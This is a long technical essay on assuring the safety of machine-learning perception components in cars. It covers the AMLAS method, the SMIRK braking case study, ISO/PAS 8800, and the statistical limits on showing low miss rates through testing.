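The team chose eight image changes using a published checklist of hazards in computer vision, including frost, brightness, contrast and defocus blur. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each change, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The limit, *t*, is the amount of visual change at which people become significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. On photographs from ImageNet, it was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for shifts in colour.

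The requirement is then:

accuracy on images changed by at most t ≥ accuracy on the original images

A second version compares the software's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. For some networks, this result overstates the problem. ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 99.53% on original images and 99.08% on images with added noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, and ResNet50's total was about 1.45. With that much uncertainty, even a network that classified every noisy image correctly would have failed, so ResNet50's failure partly reflects the size of the test. Other failures clearly reflected a loss of accuracy. On the low-resolution images of another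 collection, CIFAR-10, one network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

The first requirement compares a network only with its own score, so an inaccurate network can meet it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes if it recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness. The requirement is therefore useful only alongside a separate target for accuracy. It also gives no guidance for conditions where people themselves fail, such as when a pedestrian wears a dark coat on an unlit road, even though a car maker may want a detector that does better than a driver in those conditions.

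These numbers don't transfer to pedestrians. The task was to say whether an image contained a car, not to locate people, and even for cars the limit for frost dropped from 0.84 on ImageNet to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A maker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and images from its own cameras, which is practical because each judgement takes a fifth of a second. A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 kinds of image damage and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown.

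### Collecting the things that "pedestrian" covers

Engineers can use human experiments to decide how much fog a detector should tolerate, but not whether to show it a wheelchair. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, tried to build a list of what to include automatically. They searched Google's collection of digitised books for words that occur near "pedestrian", and kept those also associated with it in other large bodies of text. They then used software to extract relationships between people and objects from 52,010 images in five public collections. The result is a set of simple statements, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair", "pedestrian does jaywalking" and "pedestrian carrying umbrella".

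The list showed large gaps in the collections. One contained 250 relationships that appeared in none of the other four, and another contained 231 such relationships. Barzamini and colleagues took a collection called CityPersons, added 2,797 images with features it lacked, and retrained two detectors. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On test images, one detector's score rose from 0.30 to 0.39 and the other's from 0.15 to 0.27.

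Most of the second gain had little to do with the list. When they added the same number of images at random, that detector reached 0.25, so choosing images by specification added 0.02. They report no repeated training runs to show whether so small a difference is reliable. By their counts, nearly half of the test images came from the material they had added, which may explain why any extra images from the other collections helped so much. *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, by Barzamini, Shahzad and Rahimi, reports that adding wheelchair images alone also improved a detector.

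Such a list is probably valuable for its rare cases, which barely affect an average score. It still does not settle who counts as a pedestrian. The software also produced "pedestrian riding motorcycle", because the method counted every person in an image as a potential pedestrian. Someone has to decide whether a motorcyclist belongs on the list, since more searching cannot answer that question. Barzamini and colleagues do not claim that their specifications are complete.

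### Tracing a requirement down to a failure rate

The requirements for the crossing don't set a maximum failure rate for the whole car. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a rate. Its example is a network that finds lane markings for a car travelling at 31 metres per second on a US highway. Each requirement on the component has fields for context, measure, limit, number of images, probability of failure and confidence.

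| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. |
| Network | Classify with an accuracy of at least 0.889, find more than 91.0% of markings, and be right in more than 99.5% of the markings reported. |

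This goes further than the 50-metre requirement, but the reasoning has a gap at a similar point. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist from one image to the next, and calculate that the network may be wrong at most 2.7% of the time, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then set the required accuracy at 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They justify this by citing safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of offline tests, but do not show how these lead to the new figure. They still derive the two other limits on the network from the 2.7%.

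The 2.7% is hard to reproduce. The paper assumes that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 with each image and must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 images. Taken literally, this growth multiplies the initial rate by about 1,070, so the initial rate would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹³. The paper leaves the full derivations to a later one, which may supply the missing step. Another requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, although squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, it permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the higher-level requirement allows.

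To cover the operational design domain, the study starts with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, and adds others, such as rain, until together they cover everything that affects the network. It also records the conditions left out as irrelevant, such as air temperature, so a reviewer can challenge the omissions. The study leaves requirements on the data to future work, so it doesn't settle how many rainy images would be sufficient.

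### Letting failures extend the list

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, accept that any first set of requirements will have gaps and use failures to find them. They write the aim of requirements engineering as:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions *D* about the world hold and the machine behaves as the specification *S* describes, then the requirement *R* is met. A search program varies the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction in a driving simulator to find cases where the car fails to brake. Each failure within the intended domain shows that *D*, *S* or *R* needs to change.

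In their trial, a detector trained on ordinary photographs consistently missed children. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to none in good weather, and raised successful braking in moderate fog from 0% to 100%. Retraining on 50 failure examples made almost no difference. In a separate repair, the team left the network unchanged and made the car brake gently whenever the detector's confidence was at least 30%. The car then hit a child in 2 of 25 runs. The tests were small, with five runs for each type of pedestrian in the initial fog test, and the additional training images came from the same simulator as the tests.

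Changing *D* is the repair that takes the least effort and the easiest to abuse. A team can restore the argument by declaring fog outside the operational design domain, but this makes pedestrians safer only if something stops the car from driving itself in fog. The search also varies only what someone has already described. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure or promise that the cycle of repairs will end.

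The sceptics are therefore right that nobody has a complete specification, but an assessor can still check a partial one. Engineers can write down how well a detector must perform and why, which kinds of people its data must include, and how much fog or blur it must tolerate. They can also decide part of what counts as a pedestrian, as with the labelling rule that covers every person not in a vehicle, though labellers must still judge reflections and half-hidden figures. They cannot make the specification complete by decision, because a team cannot find missing cases by inspecting its own list.

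## The view that an argument about data, training and testing is enough

A specification gives engineers a reason to trust software on inputs nobody has tried. Supporters of a life-cycle argument accept that a pedestrian detector has no complete specification, but they think evidence about how the team chose its requirements, collected its images, trained the network and tested it can supply such a reason. A group at the University of York has developed this view in the most detail. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for practising engineers, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) restates and defends it.

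### Why evidence might replace a specification

Paterson and colleagues describe machine learning as development that replaces detailed specifications with representative data, and they treat the data as an encoding of what the component should do. Sceptics reply that a data set specifies the correct output only for the images in it. This objection applies to an argument that relies on the data alone, but a team that follows the York method also collects separate evidence against each way a detector could appear to perform well and still be dangerous.

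If the training images contain no wheelchair users, a written requirement on the kinds of people in the data should expose the gap. If the detector has learned to look for grass instead of people, fresh test images taken on paved streets should reveal it. If the detector is accurate but reports pedestrians too late for the car to stop, a test of the whole car should show that. These checks don't prove that the detector will be right about the next image, but a dangerous fault would go unnoticed only if every check missed it.

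Paterson and colleagues at York also recall that when software first spread quickly into safety-related systems, engineers had no settled practice for it either, and they turned to safety cases. A safety case suits an unfamiliar technology because developers must explain why they think their methods are good enough, whereas an established standard would let them follow a list. They must also write down their assumptions, so that an assessor can dispute them.

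The method covers components that finish learning before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models. A pedestrian detector is close to the ideal case for the method.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS begins after the hazard analysis, once engineers have decided what the whole system must do to be safe. At each of its six stages, the team produces evidence and uses it to complete a pattern, which is a GSN tree with blanks for the system's details. The completed trees form the safety case for the component.

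| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What the team still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the stated environment. | Descriptions of the system, the environment and the component | The hazard analysis led to the right requirements. |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the network capture the allocated ones. | The requirements, and a review of whether they are the right ones | A network that meets the numbers is safe enough. |
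| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. | Requirements on the data, three separate data sets, and checks on them | The team has thought of every feature that matters. |
| 4. Learning | The trained network meets its requirements on the developers' own test data. | A log of design decisions, and test results | The developers have not tuned the network to those tests. |
| 5. Verification | The network also meets them on data that played no part in development. | Results from independent testers | The new data resemble what the car will meet. |
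| 6. Deployment | The component meets the safety requirements inside the whole system. | Tests in realistic scenarios, and a log of errors | The scenarios represent real driving. |

Hawkins and colleagues include the scoping assumption in the argument, as an oval on the tree, but leave its defence to the safety case for the whole system. The other entries in the last column list what remains open after a team has gathered all the evidence for that stage.

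Scoping can affect how hard the later stages are. Hawkins and colleagues let a team set less demanding requirements for the learned component if another part of the system, or a person, would catch its mistakes. In their example of cancer-screening software, the requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician examines the output. During scoping, the requirements must not mention machine learning or its measures. A team can write "Identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing from 50 metres", but must leave any target for average precision until the next stage.

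The stages also form a loop. If independent tests show that the detector fails in low sun, the team may have to collect more images, train again or rewrite the requirement. Iterative development works this way anyway, and AMLAS gives the team a record of it. The strength of the claim at the verification stage still depends on the supply of fresh images.

### SMIRK as a test of the method

Borg and colleagues put all of this into practice with SMIRK, the simulated braking system from 2022. They believe theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its authors, although they invited those authors to run a workshop for them. They deliberately chose an easy domain, a country road in clear daylight with no traffic and at most one pedestrian.

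The simulator had eight human figures. The team sent each of them through 616 scenarios, varying speed, direction and distance, and also filmed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road. They then divided the figures among the three data sets: two men and one woman for training, another man and woman for the developers' tests, and a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. Engineers from a different company, who had taken no part in building the detector, ran the verification.

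The team trained YOLOv5s, an open-source network that finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image, as the detector. They did not trust it to reject every object that was not a pedestrian, so they added an out-of-distribution check, which tests whether an input looks unlike the training data. When the detector reports a pedestrian, the software cuts out the box around it, stretches the cutout to a standard shape and passes it to a second network, an autoencoder. This network compresses the picture by about 97% and then tries to rebuild it. It was trained to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild pictures of similar people well and pictures of traffic cones badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture exceeds 0.004, the software rejects the object and the car does not brake.

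The check runs only when the object is at least 10 metres away, because at close range it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people. Once it rejects an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show. The check examines only what the detector has reported, so it can remove a false alarm or cause a miss, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector overlooked.

These are the results on the verification images:

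| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to locate each pedestrian to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. The largest position error was 12.8 cm. The slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time allowed. Four further requirements were that the detector work throughout its domain and find people whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. The team tested these by comparing results for groups such as running, partly hidden, male and female pedestrians.

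The result in the first row of the table is better than it looks, because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those that showed only a cube or an empty road. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

### What the out-of-distribution check cost

Neither version of the component met every requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met them all. The requirement in the last row of the table allows two or more misses in no more than 1% of five-image sequences. The test allowed 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the change. With the check on, the result was 2.3%, which passes the test but fails the requirement. With the check off, the component easily met that requirement but raised more than twice the permitted number of false alarms, though about half of these were badly fitting boxes around real children.

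Switching the check on raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, where a miss matters most, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker.

Borg and colleagues don't calculate a miss rate for the worker at that distance, but it can be estimated from their data. Each of the three figures in the verification set went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres should show him. The check therefore caused the component to miss him in roughly 9% of those images. The overall rate in the table is 3.2% because the component did much better on the other two figures. The 7% limit applies to pedestrians as a whole, so 9% for one of them does not break it, but that rate is hard to reconcile with the requirement to find people irrespective of their appearance.

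The team did look for a weak group. They singled out children, who had caused the most errors overall, and calculated a separate miss rate for them within 50 metres. It was acceptably low, at 0.81%. Most of the errors involving children were at distances beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements covered. The team did not calculate a separate miss rate for the construction worker.

### Two collisions that counted as passes

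For the deployment stage, the team ran the whole braking system in the simulator. Six factors, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values for any two factors, and added 13 with geometric shapes. They then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

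In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. One began with a pedestrian only 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h, and hit her at 15.99. Both runs counted as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK start to brake.

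Starting to brake meets the system requirement, and perhaps no system could have avoided these collisions. But Borg and colleagues don't explain why, in the second collision, SMIRK "barely reduces the speed". At those speeds the woman and the car were about a second apart, and half a second of hard braking takes several metres per second off a car's speed, so the brakes can have acted only for an instant. The recorded delay between the radar's alert and the start of braking was zero, so perhaps the alert came late, or the simulated brakes were slow to respond.

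These tests also gave the problem with the check little chance to appear. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker.

### Thirty-four artefacts and three lessons

AMLAS prescribes 34 artefacts, which Borg and colleagues label from A to HH. Six are argument patterns and six are the arguments that fill them in. The other 22 include descriptions, requirements, data sets, the trained network, logs and test results. Some record human judgement. For example, the team reviewed the requirements in a formal inspection, where each reader studied the document alone before the group compared findings. The team added the requirements about size and appearance as a result. The safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road, and the data alone came to 185 gigabytes.

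The team drew three main lessons:

- A simulator provides poor examples of things that are not pedestrians. Nothing appears in a scene unless someone puts it there, so the only such object in the training images was a cylinder, in 0.23% of the development data.
- People misunderstand the scores. Newcomers could not see how a detected person might count as a false alarm, and the team spent a lot of time agreeing on what the measures meant.
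- Choosing the best network involves a decision about safety. By default, YOLOv5 gives 90% of the weight to an average that includes very strict standards for how well the boxes fit. The team replaced this with a simpler measure that asks only for an intersection over union of 0.5.

Borg and colleagues hoped that others would widen the domain, move SMIRK to different simulators and compare the results with physical tests. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has since been used in healthcare, aerospace and the car industry, and has informed guidance in defence. In a document published in December 2024, ISO asks car makers for much the same kind of argument.

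### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It leaves hardware faults and ordinary programming errors to ISO 26262 and concentrates on errors caused by the AI system's insufficiencies. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document. It lasts three years and can be extended once for three more, after which ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. The first term of ISO/PAS 8800 runs until late 2027.

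The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published a worked example by one of the creators of AMLAS. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what developers must supply at each phase:

- For the requirements, a link from each one to a requirement on the wider system or to a known cause of failure, and a justification that together they are reasonable. Developers must also report any part of the input space where the component does not meet them.
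- For the design, a justification that the chosen type of AI can meet the requirements, and an argument that the measures taken to reduce risk are effective.
- For the data, an analysis of what the data sets lack and how each gap could lead to a dangerous error.
- For verification and validation, tests with pass and fail criteria on the component alone, followed by confirmation that it meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle.

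The example is a network that detects stop signs. Its three safety requirements cover missed signs, false detections and errors in position. The first requires the network to find a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign. This requirement is derived from a limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins lists what the 95% depends on, including the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, and its braking distance. He gives no values, so a reader cannot recalculate the figure.

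Hawkins then replaces the three safety requirements with one, a mean average precision (the combined score for misses and false alarms) of at least 0.90. A network can meet this requirement and still miss twice as many stop signs as the original requirements allow. If it finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, it scores 0.90. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the 0.90, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires it, but Hawkins's example does not include the justification.

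Similar questions apply to the data. The requirements call for images of signs found on UK roads, in every workable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage. Hawkins's list of levels gives 1,728 combinations. The developers used about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 types of sign. That is about 1,200 images per type, fewer than the number of combinations. The developers removed signs that the UK does not use, but this did not add British signs that Germany lacks. They also found too few images of heavy rain and made up the shortfall with synthetic ones.

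For verification, different people assembled a harder set of images, with extra fog and partly hidden signs. The aim was to show that the network copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver. The chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The argument is incomplete without a measure of how well drivers read signs at that setting, which experiments on human eyesight could provide.

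Hawkins wrote the example to show how the parts of an argument fit together, and it does that well. It is not independent evidence that the approach works, and he says it omits some of the document's requirements.

### Whether following the steps shows that they suffice

A team can do everything AMLAS prescribes and still have a dangerous component. Suppose a network misreads one stop sign in 200 and no affordable change would improve it. The team can show careful requirements, balanced data, sensible training and independent tests. It has met a recognised standard in safety engineering by making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, but a car with this network still should not be on the road.

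The same difficulty affects the smaller claims. An argument that a team has dealt with every known weakness of neural networks is only as strong as the list of weaknesses, which nobody can show is complete. For many technical measures, nobody knows what result would be good enough. Some testers record "neuron coverage", the share of a network's artificial neurons that their tests activate, but no body of experience links a given percentage to a given level of safety.

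One remedy is to split the argument into two claims near the top. The first would be that the failure rate is below a target that the developers derived from an acceptable level of risk. Only independent tests can support this claim, and statistics determines how low a rate they can demonstrate. The second would be that the team has taken every further step that is worth its cost. The evidence about data and training would support this second claim. Separating the claims would prevent a team from offering hard work in place of a good enough result.

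The York group can accept most of this. Paterson and colleagues hold that the purpose of the argument in a safety case is to explain why the chosen processes are sufficient. Hawkins and colleagues want the system's safety requirements to include an acceptable level of risk, based on existing systems, published standards or the views of experts and users. On this reply, the target comes from the system's safety requirements, and the six stages are used to show that the component meets it.

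Defenders can add that the established standard, ISO 26262, has the same weakness, since it also relies on the hope that enough care leaves an acceptable risk. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks following the standard demonstrates that the risk is acceptable. But the industry can base that hope on decades of experience with conventionally developed software, and it has much less experience with learned components.

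The reply also depends on deriving the component's target from the system's, which SMIRK's developers did not do. They took the 93% accuracy figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that their system could achieve it and that it worked in system tests. They adapted the limits on misses and false alarms from earlier research. Their hazard analysis rated how severe an accident would be but did not produce an acceptable accident rate, so the 7% is not tied to any agreed limit on deaths or injuries. The objection is therefore right about SMIRK, even if AMLAS calls for something better.

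### SMIRK's claims on a real road

Borg and colleagues did not intend SMIRK for a real car, but imagining it in one is still a fair test of the argument, because an assessor should be able to learn from a safety case where its conclusion stops applying.

The claim that SMIRK does not brake for ghosts would probably be the first to fail on a real country road, which has signposts, gates, dogs and hay bales. The detector's only training examples of non-pedestrians were one cylinder and some empty scenery. The safety case clearly documents this limitation. Its description of the domain excludes every object except a single pedestrian, and the lessons list the lack of variety as a weakness.

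The claim that the data is complete would fail too. Gauerhof and colleagues had asked for a "sufficient" range of pedestrians at their crossing. SMIRK's team deliberately changed this to "all types" and "the complete range", which they could achieve because the catalogue contained only eight people. A real project couldn't collect every type of pedestrian from real streets, so it would have to go back to arguing about what is sufficient.

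The out-of-distribution check would also have far more difficulty with real people. It rejects whatever looks unlike three simulated adults, and it already rejected one simulated construction worker too often. Retraining it on real photographs would help, but a check strict enough to reject unfamiliar objects may still reject unfamiliar people. The safety case gives a weaker warning about this problem. The published results contain the figures that reveal it, but the written argument emphasises children and includes the claim that the requirements are met, so an assessor who read only the claims and conclusions would miss the problem.

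The final version of the check could miss a change in the weather. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the geometric shapes, which were too small a part of the picture. The team therefore narrowed the check to the contents of the box. This made it better at rejecting cones but no longer suited to recognising that the car has left its domain. The whole safety case depends on the car staying inside that domain, so some other part of the vehicle would have to detect when it leaves.

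The radar is another weak point, because SMIRK uses the camera only after the radar has detected something. In the simulator, every pedestrian, child or adult, had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues list this as a threat to their results and say that a sensor expert is needed to judge how realistic such signatures are. They also report that, in earlier work, some of them found that very similar tests could give considerably different results in two simulators. These limits matter because the deployment stage rests on the assumption that the test scenarios represent real driving, and no test inside a single simulator can check that.

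Borg and colleagues report that, even for the simulated version, the industrial partners were very reluctant to have their names attached in any way that might suggest liability. The project went ahead only after the team had largely removed the record of which partner contributed what. That record would matter in a safety case for a real vehicle, because an assessor needs to know who made each judgement and who is responsible for it.

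## How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

The lowest miss rate that independent tests can demonstrate depends largely on how many tests the team can run, even if the detector passes every one.

### Thirty million encounters without a miss

Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian in one encounter, which lasts from the moment the person comes into range until the car has stopped or passed. If encounters are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

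(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A team that sees no miss in 3,000 encounters can claim a miss rate below one in 1,000. It needs 30 million encounters without a miss to claim a rate below one in ten million. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so a team that wants to allow for one miss needs about 47 million encounters to make the same claim.

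The 95% describes how well the test screens out bad detectors, not the probability that this detector is good. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit still passes one test in 20, so a maker that tests 20 such detectors can expect about one to pass by luck.

### Software that would take a million years to test

Engineers met this problem long before they used learned components in cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

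Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating from the improvement after each repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A pedestrian detector is partly similar, because a computer can replay recorded encounters much faster than they happened. But the team still has to record 30 million different encounters and establish the right answer for each.

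Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its numerical targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding grade. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some limit, but not a limit low enough for avionics.

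### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article, reports that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

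It takes even more driving to show that the cars are better than human drivers, because the developer then has to measure a difference between two low rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. It criticises that calculation, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using the Gaussian bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism matters less for the 5 billion miles, because at a death rate 20% below the human one, that distance would include about 44 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a reasonable approximation.

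These figures are for whole cars on real roads. A team that tests only the detector can use recorded video, which is much cheaper to collect, but must then decide what counts as one test.

### Why counting images misleads

Tests of a camera-based component should count each encounter as a trial, rather than each image. A camera that delivers 30 images a second produces 30 million in less than 12 days. If every encounter lasts three seconds, those images come from only about 333,000 encounters, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about one in 111,000 per encounter. Counting each image as a trial would put the limit at one in ten million.

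The images within an encounter are not independent, because they show the same person in the same coat against the same background. Consider a detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, in a car that fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

If a detector either sees a person in all five images or misses them in all five, the probability of missing them in all five is 0.1. That is 10,000 times higher than for a detector whose misses are independent, although both detectors have the same score on single images.

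Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose nine in ten pedestrians are easy to see and the detector misses them in 2% of images, while the tenth is hard to see and the detector misses them in 82%. The average miss rate is still 10%. But the probability of five misses in a row is about 0.037, almost entirely because of the hard-to-see pedestrians, even though the misses are independent for any one pedestrian.

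Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Successive images of one person have much more in common than separately written programs do, so the experiment gives some reason to expect errors on those images to cluster.

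Setting the requirement and counting the results over a whole sequence is safer. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) gives an example in which the detector must find each pedestrian in the critical range "within any sequence of N images", often and precisely enough to avoid a collision. Even whole encounters can be too similar to count separately. For example, all the pedestrian images in SMIRK's final test showed the same three figures.

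### What a clean test takes for granted

The 3 ÷ n limit also depends on four conditions that more testing of the same kind cannot establish.

The test encounters must follow the operational profile, which is how likely each kind of encounter is in actual use. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in ten million by day and one in 10,000 at night. If 1% of the test encounters are at night, the average miss rate is about 1.1 in a million. If 20% of the encounters in actual use are at night, the miss rate in use is about 20 in a million. A team that knows the share of night encounters differs can weight its results to correct for it, but the limit it can support for night driving then depends on the night encounters alone. If 1% of 30 million encounters without a miss were at night, those 300,000 encounters support a limit of only one miss in 100,000 for night driving.

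The labels must be correct, because testers can count a miss only if someone recorded that a pedestrian was there. A person in dark clothes under a tree is hard for both the labeller and the detector to see, so both may miss the same people. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 10,000 and the detector misses exactly those people, the detector gets a perfect score even though its miss rate is 1,000 times the claimed one in ten million.

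The model must stay the same throughout testing. A maker that retrains its network each month has to start counting test results again each time, unless it can argue that the old results still apply. Changing the camera or confidence threshold raises the same problem.

Finally, there must be no distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs in the test and those in use. New kinds of scooter appear, fashions change and lenses get scratched, so a test that sampled last year's streets fairly may still provide little evidence about next year's.

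Burton grades the uncertainty in a safety argument by severity. He puts the statistical confidence of a test result at level 2, and the assumptions used to extrapolate from the test at levels 3 and 4, where level 4 is ignorance. Testing more encounters reduces only the level 2 uncertainty.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A team that cannot collect 30 million encounters might learn more from the images it has. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, test a network on many small variations of known inputs, and weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs. They estimate λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

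λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The sum runs over small cells that together cover all possible inputs. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. Their main example is a toy problem in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. They proceed in four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that points of different classes should never share one. From the distances between labelled points, they chose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
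2. Estimate the operational profile. They place a smooth hump over each collected data point and add up the humps, which gives every cell a probability.
3. Test the network on random points in each cell. The labelled points in a cell determine its correct answer. If there are none, the network's own majority answer counts as correct. If a cell contains points of both classes, the whole cell counts as an error.
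4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, add the results, and calculate an upper limit from the uncertainty in the estimates.

The estimate was 0.0049, or about one error in 200 inputs. Without the weighting it would have been 0.0030. The profile raised the estimate because the network's errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

There are two reasons to doubt this figure. First, the network's error rate on ordinary test points was 0.018, nearly four times as high. If those points follow the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume of their data, both figures estimate the same probability. Second, the method assumes that the network's majority answer in an empty cell is correct, so it counts the cell as correct even if the network is wrong throughout it. This may contribute to the lower figure, which Dong and colleagues attribute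 to the network's robustness. They acknowledge that the assumption is a strong one where a network performs very badly.

The upper limit, 0.004899, is also suspiciously close to the estimate, 0.004891. The paper gives the variance as 0.000004. Its formula uses the square root of the variance, 0.002, which would put the limit at about 0.0088. The printed limit makes sense only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations.

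For photographs, there are far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test the regions around a random sample of known images. They estimated an error probability of 0.00047, or about one in 2,100, for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 0.32 for one that sorts the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the estimates to 0.00018 and 0.097.

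The digit network's ordinary test error was 2.35%, about 50 times the estimate. One possible reason is that the network was trained on 60,000 of the 70,000 digits in the collection. If the sample came from the whole collection, most of the tested regions surrounded training images.

Some of the regions had extremely low error rates. Dong and colleagues estimated an error probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ around one digit. This is too low to measure by plain random sampling, so they used a form of rare-event simulation called adaptive multilevel splitting. A program generates random variations of an image, keeps the tenth that come closest to being misclassified, generates new variations near those, and repeats. Each round reaches variations about a tenth as probable as the last, so about 18 rounds can reach a probability near 10⁻¹⁸.

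The result is an error probability for uniformly random changes to the pixels of one image. A pedestrian who turns sideways or opens an umbrella changes the image far more than these do, so such a low probability is almost no evidence of how the component will handle the next pedestrian.

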